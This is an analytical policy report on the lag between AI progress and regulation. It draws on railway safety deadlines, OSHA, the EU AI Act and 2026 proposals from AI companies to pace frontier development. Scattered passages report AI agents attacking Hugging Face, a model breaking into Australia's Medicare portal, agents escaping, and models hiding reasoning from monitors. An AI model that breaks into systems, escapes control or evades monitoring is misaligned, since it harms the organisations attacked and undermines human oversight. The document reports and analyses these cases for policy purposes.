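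Railroads could also save money by waiting. At 5 per cent interest, postponing $10 billion of spending by a year saves $500 million, plus a year's maintenance. A rule change also let companies avoid the requirement on some lines by rerouting toxic chemicals, which removed about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles. Resistance is hard to distinguish from real difficulty, because companies would ask for more time whether they didn't want to spend the money or couldn't get their software to work. Fatal accidents in Washington State in 2017 and South Carolina in 2018 happened on lines where installation was still under way.

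### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applications, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026.

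Many of these duties are too general for an engineer to apply directly. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to turn such words into tests and procedures, and a company that followed their standards could presume it met the matching legal requirements. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by the end of April 2025.

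That was optimistic. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Its national members have to reach broad agreement on each draft, and most of the experts who write the drafts have other jobs. At that pace, work that began in May 2023 would have finished in May 2026, less than three months before companies had to comply.

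The standards bodies missed the 2025 deadline. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI (Euronews, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, denied that the EU was "backing down" and said the standards and guidelines had to be ready first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original date was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*).

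The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties became law on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties would have started six days later. The EU took 38 months to pass the Act and eight months to amend it, as a deadline approached that few companies could meet.

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable. The duties for high-risk systems, which take up much of the Act's text, start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Other parts of the Act already apply. Companies have had to label deepfakes since August 2026. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Generators that were already on the market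 in August also had to begin marking their output on that date so that software can recognise it.

The delay could last much longer for some products. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that a system on the market before the new dates does not have to comply unless someone changes it significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring tool sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Exempting existing machines was easier to defend for factory boilers, which wore out, than for software, which can stay in service as long as its owner likes. But AI developers often revise their products, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret "significantly".

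Campaigners blame lobbying, and Soares cites their count that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. These figures show who had access to officials, but the missing standards would have been reason enough for a delay. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement because it delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems without easing them. Raposo thinks these requirements are too demanding.

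### Regulators' staff and pay

A deadline also applies to the regulator, which may have fewer experts than the companies it supervises. In 2013 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had ten specialists and one supervisor for positive train control, and by 2015 it had 13 people giving railroads technical support. Before a railroad could put its system into regular service, these staff had to approve a safety plan that could run to more than 5,000 pages. If all 40 railroads had submitted plans of that length together, each of the 13 would have had to read about 85 pages every day to meet the FRA's own 180-day limit. The first plan took about seven months. The agency hired contractors, but two of the four largest freight railroads complained that the contractors lacked expertise. The FRA also skipped many of the railroads' tests to save staff time and travel money.

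Trained inspectors can also shorten the rule-writing stage. The American mine safety regulator must inspect every mine at least twice a year, and its officials told GAO that what inspectors learn helps them write standards. OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces and can visit only a fraction of them each year, so its staff often have to start by learning how an industry works.

New York Times reporters Satariano and Kang found similar shortages in AI regulation. They interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts for *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, published in September 2026. According to the report as carried by the Indian Express, the Commission office that carries out much of the AI Act had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The EU appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel in June 2026, two years after adopting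 the law. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told the reporters that its goal had been to "pass the law and think about implementation later".

Pay makes hiring harder. The General Schedule, the scale that covers most professional staff in the US government, was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while frontier developers were advertising research jobs that paid well above that. Some agencies, including the SEC, have separate, higher scales. Higher pay alone would not have solved the FRA's problem, because the technology was so new that few people anywhere had experience with it.

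In Washington the delay came at an earlier stage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests, but some colleagues wanted to wait until after the November elections and others did not want to restrict the industry. Five months later the bill had not come to a vote, even though AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. After the serious accident at Chatsworth, Congress had turned a prepared bill into law within weeks, but the AI incidents had killed nobody and the president opposed regulation.

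Satariano and Kang report that AI has made the gap between policy and technology one of the widest ever. Their interviews can't establish that, and several of the people they quote are campaigning for new laws. Positive train control took far longer than the AI Act, so the claim looks wrong if the gap is measured in years. It is more persuasive if we compare how much the technology changed while lawmakers worked. Trains and their brakes were much the same in 2008 as in 1997. The AI Act was still a proposal when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Developers were selling agents by the time the EU amended it. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

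### When delay is useful

That history also supports waiting. If the EU had rushed the Commission's 2021 text into law, the Act would have included no specific duties for the models behind ChatGPT, and the EU would have needed to reopen it within a couple of years.

A more advanced version of positive train control follows every train continuously from a control centre, which could let railroads run more trains on the same track and save fuel. The Congressional Research Service found no American main-line railroad installing it, partly because of the cost and partly the deadline. Railroads instead added new equipment on top of their old signals, and the Railway Age columnist complains that keeping the old systems cancelled most of the commercial benefit. Haste can also be dangerous. After 40 passengers died in a train collision in China in 2011, investigators found that the control system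 had not been tested enough.

OSHA's earliest standards are the best evidence both for and against adopting rules quickly. The law that created the agency required it to adopt existing industry standards within two years, without the usual hearings and comments. OSHA adopted about 200 in the early 1970s, and four decades later the great majority had not changed, although the machinery had. Over 30 of those years, OSHA completed only 58 significant standards. At that rate, writing 200 from scratch would have taken about a century, so workers were probably better off with outdated rules than with none. The problem was that the law did not require OSHA to revise them, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency must review its standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years.

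Delay also helps only if someone uses the time to learn. While OSHA was gathering evidence on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that severely damaged the lungs of workers in popcorn factories, manufacturers improved ventilation and switched to other ingredients. The agency could then study whether the substitutes were safe. But it spent 19 years on a standard for scaffolds, although builders have used them since antiquity. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, GAO's lead investigator, Revae Moran, said the reasons for the delay were "not documented anywhere".

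## Faster institutions or slower technology

OSHA took 19 years to finish its scaffold standard, but scaffolds changed so little in that time that the rule was still useful. A rule for AI models that took as long would describe systems nobody had used for well over a decade. People can try to narrow this gap by speeding up the institutions or slowing down the technology, and a simple model helps compare the two.

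### A model of the gap

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. T is the level a technology has reached, and I is the level that existing institutions can cope with. Institutions close a fixed share of the gap in each unit of time:

dI/dt = (T − I) ÷ τ

Here τ is the institutions' response time in years (it has nothing to do with the tau in collision avoidance). Suppose T grows at a steady rate g. After a while I grows at the same rate and stays at a constant fraction s of T, so it increases by g × s × T a year. By the equation above, it also increases by (1 − s) × T ÷ τ. Setting the two equal gives:

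s = 1 ÷ (1 + gτ)

Institutions can then cope with the technology of ln(1 + gτ) ÷ g years ago.

| Technology doubles every | Response time τ | Institutions as a share of technology | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 59% | 7.6 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 13% | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 42% | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 10 years | 42% | 6.3 |

When technology grows faster, institutions are fewer years behind but cope with a much smaller share of it. This is one reason people can look at the same history and disagree about whether the gap is growing. The share depends only on the technology's growth rate, g, multiplied by the institutions' response time, τ, so it rises from 13 to 42 per cent whether institutions respond five times faster or technology grows five times more slowly.

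A temporary halt achieves much less. If the technology in the second row stopped growing for a year, the share would rise from 13 to 21 per cent, but half of that gain would disappear within eleven months of growth resuming at the old rate.

The weakest assumption is that T and I share a scale. John Mueller raised the same objection to Ogburn's theory of cultural lag in 1938. Nobody can say that an inspectorate's staff, powers and habits amount to 13 per cent of an AI model. Technology is hard to measure even on its own, because the usual capability indexes have no natural zero, so a score can't meaningfully double. Institutions also don't respond smoothly. Congress went decades without requiring automatic train braking, then required it 34 days after a collision. The model is therefore useful for showing how the two remedies interact, but not for estimating how large the gap is for AI.

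### How much time slow adoption gives

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that institutions have more time than the pace of new AI models suggests. It separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a review journal, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Society feels most of the effects during diffusion, which can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits. On this view, T in this report's model should measure the technology in use rather than the best AI system in a laboratory, and its g is fairly low.

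Electricity is their main precedent. The economic historian Paul David described its slow spread through American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep the shafts short. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then use single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory,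 and the old ones were still profitable. David credits electrification with roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

The delay did give institutions time. American insurers and engineers agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, when factories had hardly begun to use electric motors, although electric lighting had already caused fires.

Critics reply that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their comparison of AI with personal computers. They had noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The response argues for comparisons with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to spread, and adds that a survey of adults does not capture companies'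 use of AI through their own software. It also argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions that adopt a technology, and does not show that the technology resembles earlier ones.

Some people worry more about premature rules than about slow institutions or fast technology. President Trump has said that regulation would hurt innovation and let China get ahead, according to The Indian Express. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this worry. They think drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and they prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and help society withstand failures.

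Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is an example of a rule that outlived its purpose. It limited steam vehicles on roads to 4 miles an hour, and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. These rules were defensible for heavy traction engines sharing the road with horses, but Parliament kept the requirement for a walking attendant until 1896, ten years after Karl Benz patented a motor car.

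### What the evidence from 2026 supports

Software development is the best place to test these views because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At the upper figure, releases per unit of coding fell by more than half. Something other than writing code was limiting releases, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

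But slow steps do not always stay slow. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as the number of changes grew. Checking helps slow diffusion, so if organisations respond to pressure by checking less, institutions lose time to adapt as well as some of the checks they already had.

Some of the year's worst incidents also weaken the diffusion argument, because they did not depend on customers adopting anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and an internal model broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Slow adoption gives regulators of hiring or lending software some time, but it does little to protect people from a developer's own experiments.

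The evidence on premature rules is mixed. The EU had to revise the AI Act before adopting it and again before its high-risk duties began, which supports the case for waiting. Yet waiting until harms are clear runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the technology is hard to change. The red flag rule specified in detail how to use one kind of machine. A duty to report incidents or admit an inspector assumes much less about the technology, so it is less likely to become absurd.

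### Whether past machines are a fair guide

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) examines whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to many further inventions, and the microscope did because it helped people do research. If AI resembles the microscope, and especially if it speeds up research on AI, its growth rate could itself increase. The history of electrification would then be a poor guide to how much time institutions have, because the dynamo did not directly help engineers design better dynamos.

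Chess raises a related doubt about human supervision. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that the former champion Garry Kasparov, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, promoted teams of a human and a computer and argued for years that they beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where they credit the computer's speed, but think that in many other fields people already perform close to the best possible level because much of what happens is chance. In reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had levelled off at around 40 per cent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90, so much better results were possible than people had achieved. One case can't show how many fields are like it, but it does make present human performance a poor guide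 to what is possible.

Danzig (2022), a former US Navy secretary, suggests in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that markets and bureaucracies are precedents for AI. Like AI, they process more information than any one mind could, by reducing the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and finding patterns in them. All three can be opaque and rigid, and can miss whatever the inputs leave out. People once found markets and bureaucracies alien, then came to depend on them, and when they failed, governments brought in auditors, inspectors and judges. Danzig expects AI to follow a similar path.

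Engineers usually test a machine thoroughly and then accept it. Danzig would treat an AI system more like a junior official, who passes an exam but then goes through probation, supervision and audits before receiving wider responsibilities. The British boiler insurers worked in a similar way, and their repeat visits mattered more than the first one. The approach fits AI less well in one respect, because an official stays the same person through six months of probation, while a developer may replace a model three times in that period, leaving each new version with a record based partly on earlier ones.

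Danzig also says the precedent is not very reassuring, because controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries and AI will allow much less time. He thinks the most immediate danger is how existing markets and bureaucracies use AI. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since competing companies were training the agents that escaped. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a compatible criticism of forecasts that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

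### Ways to speed up institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to Tolkien's hobbits and political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Lawmakers and regulators have tried several ways to respond faster.

Medical regulators can approve changes to a device in advance. Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make to its software, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency's target for reviewing an ordinary application is 90 days, so a company without a plan that retrained its model every three months and needed approval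 each time would almost always have an application pending.

These plans cut delay by design, but to learn how they affect patients, researchers would have to compare devices updated under a plan with devices whose updates went through a new agency review. The plans also work only for products with a narrow purpose. A maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays can say in advance what a better version will do, but the developer of a general-purpose agent often can't.

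Regulatory sandboxes let companies test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. (They are unrelated to the software sandboxes that confine AI agents.) Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital in the two years after entering than similar companies that had not yet entered. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention. But the result does not show whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards, the effects that would shorten τ.

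An expiry date forces lawmakers or regulators to review a rule, as the SEC did with its trial pauses in share trading. Laws that apply expiry dates broadly have a weaker record. Colorado passed the first such law for state agencies in 1976 and about 35 states soon followed, but several later abandoned the reviews because they took so much time. Expiry dates also favour a rule's opponents, who need only delay its renewal. They suit technical limits that an agency can renew on its own better than duties that a divided legislature would have to pass again.

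The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate for a given type of failure, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fell short. Hadfield and Clark expect these firms to hire experts and change their methods faster than a public agency could.

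A company might, however, choose the most lenient private regulator, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem using game theory. In its model, if the government pays private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators have little reason to improve their tools. Paying regulators unless they missed something they should have caught worked better. The government would then have to find the missed cases itself, so licensing private regulators reduces the need for public expertise but doesn't remove it.

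AI can also do part of the oversight. If oversight tools improve as fast as the systems they check, τ falls as g rises and the gap stays constant. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. A model could read the 5,000-page safety plans that overwhelmed American railway inspectors. But AI reviewers can share the faults of the systems they review. Reading was also seldom the slowest step. The American stock exchanges, for example, took years just to agree on a design for their audit trail.

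### The case for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) shows when slow adoption of a productive technology isn't a loss, although economists usually treat it as one. In the paper's model, a new technology makes many sectors more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some of the damage is irreversible for sectors that have already adopted the technology.

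A simpler example shows the reasoning. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year but has a one-in-five chance of causing $100 billion in irreversible damage, and waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous. Adopting it now brings $10 billion in the first year at an expected cost of $20 billion, so waiting is better by $10 billion. If the technology were twice as productive and the possible damage also doubled, waiting would be better by $20 billion.

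Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is usually best to adopt a new technology slowly at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth makes slower adoption best. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage. Taxing it at the same rate in every sector helps but is generally not enough, because the right pace of adoption differs between sectors.

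The argument for waiting depends on people learning in the meantime. Waymo's record shows that people learn much about a technology only by using it, which a ban would have prevented. In such cases, people learn more from limited use than from waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also concerns adoption, whereas most of the 2026 proposals would slow the development of AI models.

### Calls from inside the AI companies

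In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a pessimistic 2025 forecast, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By September the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

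Amodei set out a plan for legislation on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down enough to stay safe. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human oversight. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, including risk assessments before training, tests that could lead the government to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), licensed independent bodies could do the testing instead of an agency, an arrangement close to what Hadfield and Clark suggest.

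The model above can roughly estimate the effect of such a wait. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and each advance depends on the last. An extra 60 to 90 days would make each generation take 2 to 2.5 times as long. Institutions with a ten-year response time would then cope with 22 to 27 per cent, instead of 13 per cent, of a technology that would otherwise double every year. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

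Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue. In the model, even a six-week halt in all AI progress would raise the institutions' share by only about one percentage point, so most of the benefit has to come from the work done during the delay.

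*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how outsiders could know the delay happened, since nobody saw the original date. Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus and announced it to the public eleven days after listing its shares. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The METR team inside Anthropic could in principle check the dates and compliance with the 14-day rule, but the company still decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

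Others think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei's belief that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices. He argues that the leader also encourages its rivals to go faster, and that safer practices don't make up for the added speed if even the leader's best practices are inadequate.

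### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that there should be a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, which can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. For the first threshold, they suggest asking whether people can still monitor what the models do.

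The idea has changed since OpenAI first raised it in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might agree to cap annual growth in AI capability at a certain rate. That would limit g regardless of what institutions did. The 2026 proposal would instead hold the technology back until particular safeguards exist. If it worked, slow institutions would delay the technology instead of falling further behind it. The proposal would also give companies a strong reason to help build the safeguards, or to lower the standard for them.

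OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what a working rule would need. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify consequences for a company that breaks the rule.

It does suggest using a measure called perplexity alongside other tests. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning. Perplexity shows how uncertain the model's text predictions are. If the model always gave the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. "Loss" is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

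Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but gives three objections to a limit based on loss. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

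| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The remaining objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models the wrong aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

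The table is a convincing argument against a limit on loss alone. It is a weaker argument against Altman and Brockman's proposal, which included other evaluations, because a capability test would have caught o3. The concern about reinforcement learning is harder to answer by adding tests, because the limit would still restrict pretraining more than reinforcement learning. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But a model's ability to evade monitoring is becoming harder to judge. Kaplan concedes that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to.

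### Verification and rivalry between states

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I arms agreements in 1972 without inspections on each other's territory. Each side could instead watch the other's missile sites by satellite. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim uses this history to argue that verification matters more than agreement. He thinks a company can admit outside assessors and still compete on speed, whereas collective restraint would require it to give up what the market rewards. He supports international talks but would not make safety depend on their success.

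It is also harder to check whether AI developers are showing restraint than to count missiles. Normally only the developer can measure a model's pretraining loss, and two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and units. Governments could count AI chips instead, since large training runs need many of them and data centres are difficult to hide. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. Computing power, which outsiders can check most easily, is therefore becoming a less informative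 measure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Embedded assessors could confirm these figures at American companies, but that would not help a government learn what is happening in another country.

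The usual objection to slowing American AI development is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, published methods and sometimes stolen secrets. If American companies delayed each new model by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for a model to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink.

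Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, though perhaps by less than one would expect. If each step in capability needs ten times as much computing power, a company that gives up half of its supply loses about 0.3 of a step. This analysis assumes that Chinese developers benefit as much from following American work as ChinaTalk estimates. If they depend on it less, or can steal models that American companies have not released, a slowdown would reduce the lead further. Still, the analysis weakens the claim that the United States can't act without a treaty.

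An AI treaty is not close. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 but did not agree on safety protocols, and Trump told the United Nations that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The White House did take steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it also would not require either government to prove what it is training.
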